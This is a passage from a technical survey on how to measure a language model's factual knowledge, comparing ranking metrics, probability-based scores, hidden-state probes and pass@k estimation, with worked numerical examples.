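The judge has slightly lower precision than exact matching but much higher recall. The higher recall matters for K because exact matching would label most correct answers as wrong, and a scoring function that ranked those answers highly would then get a lower K.

The judge's perfect recall is uncertain because it rests on a small sample. The judge rejected 311,324 answers to the spouse questions, and the researchers checked 135 of them and found no mistakes. That result is statistically compatible with an error rate of about 2%, which would mean nearly 7,000 wrongly rejected answers. This is about twice the estimated 3,426 answers that the judge or exact matching correctly accepted. The true number is probably much lower, since most rejected answers name a different person. Gekhman and colleagues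 expect recall to be slightly below 100%.

Even a perfect judge would repeat the dataset's errors, because it only compares answers with the gold answer. The researchers removed questions with more than one gold answer, but if Wikidata lists only one of a person's two spouses, naming the other counts as a wrong answer.

A single wrong label usually changes K only slightly but can change K* a lot. If the judge had accepted "BMW engines" for the B58, there would be three answers marked correct, three marked wrong and nine pairs. The probe ranks "BMW engines" below "BMW Group", so its ranking would match the labels on eight of the nine pairs. Its K would fall from 1 to 0.89, and its K* from 1 to 0. For this reason, the researchers use K as their main measure.

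### Why K stays within one question

K resembles AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. AUC is the chance that a random correct item scores above a random incorrect one, with half credit for ties. For the answers to a single question, AUC and K differ only in how they treat ties. But researchers usually compute AUC over a whole dataset, so they also compare a correct answer to one question with a wrong answer to another.

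This can completely change the result. Suppose that one question asks who wrote *Hamlet* and has nine correct candidates, all versions of Shakespeare's name, and one wrong one. Another asks who wrote an obscure novel and has one correct candidate and nine wrong ones. Two invented scoring functions give these scores:

| | *Hamlet*: nine correct | *Hamlet*: one wrong | Novel: one correct | Novel: nine wrong | K on each question | Pooled AUC |
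|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Function 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.19 |

Pooling the questions gives ten correct answers, ten wrong ones and 100 pairs. In 81 of those pairs, the correct answer is about *Hamlet* and the wrong one is about the novel. Function 1 ranks all 81 pairs correctly because it gives high scores to anything about *Hamlet*, yet it ranks a wrong answer first on both questions. Function 2 gets those 81 pairs wrong, even though it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one within each question.

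Real scores show a milder version of the same problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes pooled AUC as a weighted average:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUC between questions,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. If a dataset has only one answer per question, λ is 0 and pooled AUC can't show whether a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Bulut also reconstructed a published result in which signals from the start of a model's reasoning seemed to predict whether it would solve a maths problem. The pooled AUC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than chance. The signals seemed to show how hard the problem was rather than how the attempt was going.

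In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap across five models and three maths and science benchmarks. One measure of how certain a model is about its next tokens had an AUC of 0.799 when responses to all questions were pooled, but only 0.583 for pairs of responses to the same question. About 99% of the pooled pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUC contained almost no information about same-question comparisons. Both studies used reasoning problems, and the gap could be larger or smaller for factual questions.

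The distinction also matters in practice. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of getting a model's confidence in its own answers, using each to weight votes among sampled answers. The best-calibrated method, whose stated confidence best matched how often the model was right, ranked the correct answer higher in only 52.2% of same-question pairs and reduced the number of samples needed by only 10%. P(True) ranked the correct answer higher in 62.3% of pairs and reduced the number of samples needed by 46%. Ordering the four methods by the same-question measure also ordered them by usefulness, though with only four methods this would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

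Their measure is almost the same as K, but it pools the pairs from all questions, whereas K averages each question's result. A question with 15 correct and 15 wrong answers therefore contributes 225 pairs and one like the B58 question contributes eight, though both count equally under K.

### Leaving out related facts

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is limited because it leaves out related facts, which they hope future work will add. For the B58, one could also ask what kind of vehicle it is and what BMW's B58 is, then calculate K for each question. This would help to rule out luck, because if a random score has a 1 in 15 chance of a perfect ranking on one question, it has a 1 in 225 chance of a perfect ranking on both of two independent questions of the same size.

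However, someone can know who makes a bus without knowing much else about it, and there is no obvious rule for which related facts a model must know. Requiring all of them would be about as strict as the coherence definition. Each extra question would also need its own samples, labels and scores, and the researchers already describe the resources their method needs as a key limitation.

The omission matters most for the claim that Gemma 2 knows who makes the B58, and less for comparing scoring functions, since they all score the same candidate answers. But a probe trained on correct and wrong answers could learn a superficial pattern that the output probabilities don't reflect, and asking questions about related facts would be one way to check for this.

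## Scores read from output probabilities

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scoring functions, and other researchers have proposed several more. All of them use a model's output probabilities, but they can rank the same answers differently.

### Whole-answer probability

The simplest score is the probability that the model generates exactly the candidate answer. For a question q and an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ,

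P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

On the B58 question, Gemma 2 assigns "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, so about 12 in 1,000 samples at temperature 1 should be "Volvo". This probability is more directly linked to what users would see than any other score is.

Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score low even when they are correct. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

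P_norm(a | q) = P(a | q)^(1/n).

This can reverse the order of two answers, which is how "BMW Group" overtook "Volvo" on the B58 question:

| Answer | Label | Tokens | Probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Correct | 2 | 0.0121 | 0.0121^(1/2) = 0.110 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0015^(1/3) = 0.114 |

The published scores fit these token counts, which presumably include a token that marks the end of the answer. "BMW Group" starts with "BMW", to which Gemma 2 assigns a very high probability, and in a geometric mean a likely token partly offsets an unlikely one.

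Predictable endings have the same effect. Suppose that a wrong answer's first token has probability 0.01 and its next three have 0.99 each. Its normalised score is 0.31, higher than that of a correct one-token answer with probability 0.2, although the model would generate the wrong answer only about 1 time in 100.

### Different wordings of one answer

A model divides its probability among all the ways of writing an answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. The probability that goes to "Bathtub" is taken away from "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "Puddle" can get a higher probability. Similarly, when asked for the most populous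 nation in North America, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings, though this doesn't always change the result. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings can't affect which option scores highest if the total probability of all strings outside the options is less than the gap between the top two options. For the B58, the gap between "BMW" and "Volvo" is 0.749 and all other strings share at most 0.227, so competition can't explain why "BMW" scores higher than "Volvo".

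Summing also requires deciding which wordings count as the same answer. If every name for a company gets that company's total, Volvo's names score 0.012 and BMW's score 0.762. K is then 0.25 if "BMW engines" counts as a name for BMW and 0.5 if it doesn't, compared with 0.375 for the plain probability.

Holtzman and colleagues instead divide by the answer's probability without the question:

score(a) = P(a | question) / P(a | generic prompt).

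The generic prompt can be as short as "? the answer is:". The score is how many times more probable the answer is after the question than after the generic prompt. Suppose "U.S. of A." has probability 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "Canada" has 0.01 and 0.005. After the question, "Canada" is ten times as probable as "U.S. of A.", but its score is 2 and the score of "U.S. of A." is 100.

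This score was the best or tied for best on most of the datasets tested, at every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but no score was best in every case. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Probability | Length-normalised | Divided by probability without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
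| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest reasons for the exceptions. Many wrong continuations in HellaSwag are strange text in themselves, so dividing by the text's own probability discards useful evidence. The right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, which already have a high probability. Holtzman and colleagues also suggest that length normalisation works partly because it approximates this division. Most tokens are about equally common, so an answer with more tokens is usually a rarer string.

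To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed the questions in a dataset about causes and effects. The original questions compared "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as endings for "The bar closed because". The reversed questions compared how probable each reason made "the bar closed". The model then scores the same string for every option, so wordings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the answer about 55 times less probable in the original direction and made almost no difference in the reversed direction.

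They conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does worse, but their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability for four of the eight model sizes, left one unchanged and lowered three, including the two largest. For the largest GPT-3, plain probability scored 83.6% on the reversed questions and 85.2% on the originals, where the divided score reached 89.2%.

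### The share of probability on correct answers

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin and colleagues published in 2021, asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. It has two multiple-choice scores. For MC1, one true answer competes with several false ones, and the model gets credit only if the true one has the highest probability. For MC2, there can be several true answers, and the score is their share of the probability:

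MC2 = total probability of the listed true answers / total probability of all the listed answers.

Two invented models show how far these can diverge. For Model A, MC1 uses its most probable true answer.

| | True answers | False answers | MC1 | MC2 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Model A assigns more total probability to true answers than to false ones, but its most probable single answer is false. It still gets credit under MC2 because the score adds up the probabilities of the different true answers. This partly solves the problem of competing wordings.

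However, MC2 depends on which answers the benchmark's creators listed. If they add a rewording of a false answer, MC2 falls although the model hasn't changed. MC2 also excludes unlisted answers. A model that assigns a probability of 0.0002 to the only listed true answer and 0.0001 to the only listed false one scores 0.67, although it would almost never produce either.

Both scores rate each answer without showing the model the alternatives. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) instead lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of their letters. Each letter is a single token, so an answer's length and wording don't affect the comparison. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, but this pattern did not appear when the models could see the options.

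### Removing the subject or the relation

A model can give the right answer a high probability without knowing the fact. For example, it might guess that the actor Jean Marais spoke French because his name sounds French. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, proposed a score called KaRR to detect this. For a subject s, relation r and object o,

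KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ].

P(o | s) is the probability of the object when the prompt names the subject but could be about any relation, and P(o | r) is its probability when the prompt gives the relation but could be about any subject. Each probability combines many names and phrasings, so KaRR also reduces the problem of competing wordings.

Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 when asked for Shakespeare's occupation, 0.01 across all kinds of sentences about Shakespeare, and 0.02 across the occupations of all kinds of people. The two ratios are 30 and 15, and KaRR is √450, or about 21. This is just below the cutoff of 22, so the fact would count as unknown. Dong and colleagues chose the cutoff so that the share of facts known to GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, would match human ratings on 200 facts.

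Dong and colleagues then tested KaRR on false facts, made by replacing the right answer with one that GPT2-XL often gives for that relation. A good measure should reject these and accept many true facts. The table's rates for true facts are calculated from the differences they report.

| Test | False facts accepted | True facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer ranked first | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Answer in the top ten | 64.3% | 17.0% |
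| Average probability over several prompts | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| KaRR | 1.9% | 16.9% |

KaRR accepts as many true facts as the top-ten test and far fewer false ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the top-ten test, because the false answers came from GPT2-XL's top five predictions when the prompt left out the subject.

KaRR also agreed better with human ratings of whether GPT2-XL knew each of 410 facts. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.32 for the average probability over the same prompts. The raters relied on text that GPT2-XL generated, so their ratings can't show whether KaRR detects knowledge that the model fails to express.

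The formula also makes it almost impossible for some facts to count as known. P(o | s, r) can't exceed 1, so KaRR can pass 22 only if P(o | s) × P(o | r) is below 1/484. If a model gives "English" a probability of 0.3 as the native language of an unspecified person, P(o | s) must be below 0.007 for a particular English speaker to pass the threshold. A model could be certain of the right answer and still fail because the answer is easy to guess. That may be reasonable for a test of evidence, but a low KaRR doesn't show that a model lacks the fact.

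### Looking among the most probable tokens

Another approach is to check whether the correct answer is among the model's most probable outputs, even if it isn't ranked first. If a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but "Olympia" is its second choice, it arguably has some knowledge of the capital. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most probable next tokens.

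Many tokens are only pieces of words, so Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer. This makes accidental matches easy. For instance, the common token "and" would match "Finland", and with k = 100 there are many chances for such a match.

Some models' results look too good. Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B correctly answered only 1.2% of questions about the most popular entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, yet its Hits@100 was 75.3%. Meta's Llama 3 8B had a Hits@100 of 90.5%. Its Hits@5 is uncertain, because the text gives 57.9% but the detailed results range from 36.9% to 48.3%, depending on how popular the entities are.

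Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures real knowledge, partly on the grounds that it ranks models differently from accuracy. But accidental matches could also change the ranking. Counting how often the same tokens match the answers to unrelated questions would be a useful check.

They also ran a stricter test. Their prompt told the models to say "unsure" when they didn't know the answer. When a model said this, the researchers removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue from there. A three-letter match is not enough in this test because the model has to finish the answer.

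This recovered far fewer facts. On the same popular DBpedia questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama 3 70B had the largest gain, from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral 7B gained only 0.2 points. Some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses.

### Asking the model to judge an answer

P(True) scores an answer by how likely the model is to label it true, instead of how likely the model is to generate it. In Kadavath and colleagues' version, the prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". They then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two options.

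If z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the two option tokens, a softmax over just those tokens gives

P(True) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)).

Dividing the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B gives a score that depends only on the logit margin, z_A − z_B. Gekhman and colleagues instead define P(True) as the plain probability of the token "True", which also depends on how much probability goes to other tokens.

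The two versions can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer gets a probability of 0.45 for true and 0.15 for false, and another gets 0.50 and 0.40. The plain probability ranks the second answer higher, but the softmax over the two tokens ranks the first higher, with 0.75 against 0.56.

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it much better calibrated but did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

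Gekhman and colleagues found that P(True) beat both plain and length-normalised probability for each of the three models on each of the four relations. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked poorly. Without P(True), the measured gap between internal and external knowledge would have been larger.

### Why recognising an answer differs from producing it

A model has to choose the right tokens from its whole vocabulary, one after another, to produce an answer, but it only has to choose between two options to judge one. The prompt for judging also already contains the name the model might have failed to retrieve.

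In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested how this difference arises. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali" being the cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari". The training text only stated the facts. They then asked each model either to name the cure or to judge a proposed one, and scored the judgments on both accepting the right answer and rejecting a wrong one.

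The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them, and a model could judge answers well above chance when it could produce almost none. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than judgement. However, judging an answer may require less than full knowledge of the fact. A vague association between the two names might be enough for a model to accept "Hoibalbali" if the wrong candidate has no such association.

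When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to the same question, the models switched to producing the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers. P(True) would then be high for both and might not rank the new one first, whereas the plain probability would. Similarly, Gemma 2 could have given "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equal scores because both names have some association with "B58".

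Output probabilities can also rank answers correctly when the model can't produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters to tell correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Each route's score was how much more probable it was under the trained model than under the original. The scores accurately separated correct from incorrect routes, although the trained model couldn't generate a single correct one. This is possible because a correct route can become much more probable than before and still be very unlikely. Since the model was trained to make this distinction, the result doesn't show that it had this knowledge beforehand.

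Models are also biased towards accepting answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was better at judging answers that the researchers supplied, especially implausible ones.

Among the wrong answers, Gemma 3's probability of generating an answer did not predict whether the model would accept it (AUC 0.481, about chance). This suggests that the model judges answers using information that the generation probability doesn't contain.

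*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a further bias in six models that answered questions about medical images. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even though the prompt did not reveal which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

If the same is true for factual questions, P(True) could score the wrong candidates too high in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, and so understate external knowledge, because the model produced those candidates but usually not the gold answer. A probe might avoid this bias because its training data includes the model's own wrong answers, labeled as wrong.

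## Scores read from hidden states

Researchers can also score an answer with a probe, which takes a hidden state as input. Unlike the scores above, a probe must be trained on labelled answers, so its score reflects the training data as well as the model.

### How to build a probe

Gekhman and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They gave the model a question followed by a candidate answer, formatted as if the model had just generated it.
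2. They took the hidden state h, a list of several thousand numbers, from one layer.
3. They repeated this for many answers labelled correct or wrong, then fitted a logistic regression. This finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels.
4. They used the fitted formula to score new answers:

score(q, a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The score always rises with w·h, so changing b moves every score up or down without changing their order. K therefore doesn't depend on b, but a rule that accepts answers scoring above 0.5 does.

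### Choices that change the score

The **layer** matters because a model builds up information gradually. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes probes that detect whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, their AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 but about 0.95 by layer 16. Trying every layer and reporting the best test result would overstate performance, since the best of many results is partly luck. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by using about 200 separate questions to choose the layer.

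The choice of **token** matters because a hidden state can reflect only its own token and earlier ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness is concentrated at the tokens of the exact answer. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, a city on the river", a probe should do better at "Hartford" than at the end of the sentence. The choice probably matters less in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, who asked the models only for a name.

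A more complex **classifier** can detect more complicated patterns, but it may also work out the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the right result of a calculation even when the model gave a wrong one. The study concludes that the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information about the result already in the hidden state than doing the arithmetic themselves from the numbers in the question.

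A probe can't calculate who makes the Volvo B58, but it can still learn superficial patterns. Simple linear probes, like the one above, limit this risk, and control tasks can test for it. Linear probes are often good enough. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a search over classifier sizes often selected a linear probe.

Finally, a probe learns whatever best separates its **training labels**. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also covers conclusions that models wrote themselves. Keyword matching labelled 15.7% of these conclusions correct, while two language-model judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword labels depend partly on wording, so a probe can predict them by detecting wording. Gekhman and colleagues describe a similar risk when a probe is trained on gold answers paired with wrong answers that researchers invented. A model usually gives invented answers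 a low probability, so the probe may learn to detect probability instead of correctness.

### Knowing the question or recognising the answer

Many researchers instead let the model answer each question and label its answers. Gekhman and colleagues use four cases to explain a different risk they see in this approach. The examples in the table are typical, but others are possible.

| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong |
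|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | A: its usual answer | B: an occasional slip |
| **Model doesn't know the answer** | C: a lucky guess | D: an unlucky guess |

Models are usually right when they know the answer and wrong when they don't, so most of the training data falls into cases A and D. A probe can therefore do well by detecting whether the model knows the answer, without detecting whether the candidate answer is correct.

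Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions and gets 90 right, and doesn't know the answers to another 100 and gets 5 right. A probe that accepts every answer to the first group and rejects every answer to the second correctly judges 185 of the 200 answers, or 92.5%. But it gives all candidate answers to the same question the same score, so its K is 0.

Models seem to carry a signal of this kind. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken after the model had read a question but before it generated anything. The probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right, in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other knowledge datasets. The probes could not have been scoring a particular answer, because the model had not yet produced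 one.

Gekhman and colleagues' remedy, **knowledge-aware probing**, trains the probe only on cases A and B. They assumed that a model probably knows an answer if greedy decoding produces it. For each question that greedy decoding answered correctly, they used that answer as the correct example and sampled at temperature 2 to find a wrong one. The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, and using half as many gave nearly the same performance. They removed any question that was also in the test set. For the spouse questions, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because knowing who one person married also tells you who their spouse married.

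Each training question comes with one correct and one wrong answer, so a probe gains nothing by detecting which questions the model knows. This would also hold for questions the model doesn't know. Training uses known questions because the hidden states should then contain information about which answer is right.

Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether ordinary training data would have given them a probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer. Such a probe can't rank candidate answers to the same question, so it would lower measured internal knowledge. This problem therefore can't explain why they measured more knowledge with their probe than with the external scores.

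The training data could have given the probe a different shortcut. The correct answers all came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from high-temperature sampling, so the correct ones were usually more probable and perhaps more normal in style. The probe could have learned to detect either property. On the B58 question, however, it ranked the least probable answer first, so it wasn't simply following probability there. The training questions were also easier than the test questions. With greedy decoding, the models answered only about 21% of the test questions correctly.

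### Judging one answer or ranking several

The same confusion affects studies that test probes on single statements. Suppose a model guesses that Scania makes an obscure bus. If its hidden state reflects its uncertainty, a probe can correctly predict that the answer is wrong even though the model doesn't know who makes the bus. Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking all the candidate answers to one question is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact, because uncertainty about the question applies to every candidate.

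In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about facts that appear in the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of language models. They trained a linear probe on one correct and one wrong answer per question, then averaged the probe's probability over only the correct answers in the test set. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 84% on rare facts, although the model chose the right option only 54% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express.

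This average leaves out the wrong answers, so a probe that gave every answer, right or wrong, a probability of 0.84 would also score 84%. Unlike a ranking, the average therefore depends on the probe's calibration. On the B58 question, the probe's scores for the two correct answers are 0.465 and 0.080, which average only 0.27 even though K is 1. Raising b by 2 would lift the average to 0.63 and leave the ranking unchanged.

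Ye and colleagues also report a ranking measure, in which a classifier scores all four options and the highest-scoring one counts as its choice. The table compares the measures for common facts and for facts about things that appear only once in the training data.

| | 7B: common | 7B: rare | 32B: common | 32B: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the right option | 86.5% | 53.6% | 92.2% | 68.2% |
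| Average probe probability for correct answers | 82.3% | 84.3% | 72.3% | 84.3% |
| Classifier ranks the right option first | 90.8% | 75.7% | 93.0% | 79.4% |

The average suggests that the largest model encodes rare facts better than common ones. The ranking measure gives the opposite result, which matches the pattern in the model's own answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the two measures use different classifiers and input formats. The 7B and 32B models also have the same average for rare facts to two decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

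On rare facts, the classifier still beats the model on the ranking measure, by 22 points for the 7B model and 11 for the 32B model. But some of this gap may not reflect knowledge. Ye and colleagues also tested questions about events after OLMo 2's release, whose answers the model can't have stored. On one set of these questions, the 7B classifier ranked the right option first 52.9% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the model and 25% for random guessing. The classifier probably used clues in the questions and options. On a second set, the classifier scored 34.6% and the model 33.9%, so the size of this effect seems to depend on how the questions were written.

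### Truth, recall or confidence

A probe that predicts correctness could be detecting whether an answer is true, whether the model is recalling something about the subject, or how confident the model is. Recent studies support each of these explanations.

The evidence about truth in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* comes from logic problems. Qwen3-0.6B had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

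Some of this came from how plausible the conclusions sounded on their own, since the AUC only fell from 0.962 to 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. The premises mattered much more for invalid conclusions that used the same words but swapped the roles of two things. For these, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. The hidden states must therefore contain information about whether the premises support the conclusion. But the premises were in the prompt, so this doesn't show that hidden states also distinguish true from false facts that a model learned in training.

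Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested such facts and concluded that hidden states mainly reflect recall. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago might wrongly say he was born there, and it would draw on the same association to answer correctly that he studied there.

They collected one greedy answer to each of 12,293 questions based on Wikidata. To measure how much an answer depended on the subject, they blocked later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

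They then trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUC of probes on the last token's hidden state and of the answer's probability.

| | Llama 3 8B: probe | Llama 3 8B: probability | Mistral 7B: probe | Mistral 7B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Associated errors | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

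The probes were much worse at detecting associated errors, as one would expect if they mostly detect recall. However, this result is partly due to how the method defines associated errors, which is by their resemblance to correct answers in one respect inside the model. The probes still did better than chance on these errors, while the answer's probability did not. This suggests that the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond recall, though not enough to detect errors reliably.

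Kumaran and colleagues provide evidence that probes can detect a model's confidence. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's hidden state at the line break just after its answer to a trivia question, to predict whether the model would accept that answer when asked to check it. The AUC was 0.986 for all answers and 0.958 for wrong answers alone. Among the wrong answers, the probe must have been detecting the model's confidence in them rather than their correctness, since none were correct.

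A correctness probe could use this verdict. Because Gemma 3 also accepts most of its wrong answers, a probe that detected only the verdict would have an AUC of 0.65 for correctness. But the hidden state may contain more than the verdict. When the model changed a wrong answer, a probe at the same token predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for a combination of signals from the model's outputs. The probe's result is only slightly better than chance, but the model hadn't yet produced the new answer when it computed that hidden state.

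These studies don't settle what the probe in the B58 example detects. The result for associated errors is probably the most relevant, because Gekhman and colleagues chose distractors that the model is likely to give as answers, and "BMW" is strongly associated with "B58". But Cheang and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so their AUC, unlike K, is pooled across questions. A better test would group each question's distractors by how strongly they depend on the subject and calculate K for each group. If a probe still ranked correct answers above the strongly associated distractors, recall alone would be a poor explanation of its scores.

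## Repeated sampling and pass@k

A model that gives a wrong answer once might give the right one on another try. Researchers can check this without access to hidden states by sampling many answers to a question and seeing whether any are right. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. The average of pass@k over a set of questions is also called coverage.

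### Estimating pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples and record whether any is right, but this gives a noisy result because each question yields only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples, counted the c correct ones, and estimated pass@k for k up to 100 with the formula

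pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The formula is based on picking k of the n samples at random. There are C(n, k) possible groups, all equally likely. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain no correct answer, because all their members come from the n − c wrong samples. The fraction in the formula is therefore the share of groups with no correct answer, and the remaining groups contain at least one.

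Suppose one of ten samples is correct and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, 126 leave out the correct one, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. This makes sense because a random half of the samples includes any particular sample half the time.

The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k tends to underestimate pass@k because it treats c/n, which is only an estimate, as the true success rate. Here it gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If the true rate is 0.1, pass@5 is 0.41, but ten samples contain exactly one correct answer only 39% of the time and none 35% of the time. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the first formula gives 0.41 and the shortcut gives 0.35. The shortcut's average is too low because overestimating the success rate raises its result by less than underestimating the rate by the same amount lowers it.

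Researchers have to estimate pass@k for each question and then average the estimates. Suppose a model gets the same 20% of questions right on every attempt and the rest wrong. Its pass@100 is 20%, but calculating it from the average success rate of 0.2 gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰⁰, or almost 100%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that, as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions that the model has some chance of getting right.

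Pass@k often approaches its limit slowly as k grows. For a single question, each extra sample multiplies the chance that every sample fails by the same factor, so that chance soon becomes small unless the success rate is tiny. Averaged over a set of questions, pass@k rises more slowly because the hard ones need hundreds or thousands of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that a form of power law often fits the curve of this average against k.

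pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the correct sample. In the programming tests, running each program showed whether it worked. For factual questions, researchers use the gold answer. A model therefore gets full credit for one correct answer among 99 wrong ones, even if neither the model nor its user could tell which to believe.

### Counting how often the model is right

At large k, pass@k hides big differences in reliability. If a model answers one question correctly in 5% of samples and another in 95%, its pass@100 is 0.994 on the first and almost exactly 1 on the second. The share of correct samples still shows the difference.

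In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues used this idea to sort facts into four categories, in a scheme called SliCK. They put each question to a model several times, with different worked examples in the prompt:

- **HighlyKnown:** greedy decoding always gives the right answer.
- **MaybeKnown:** greedy decoding sometimes gives the right answer.
- **WeaklyKnown:** greedy decoding never gives the right answer, but sampling sometimes does.
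- **Unknown:** neither ever gives the right answer.

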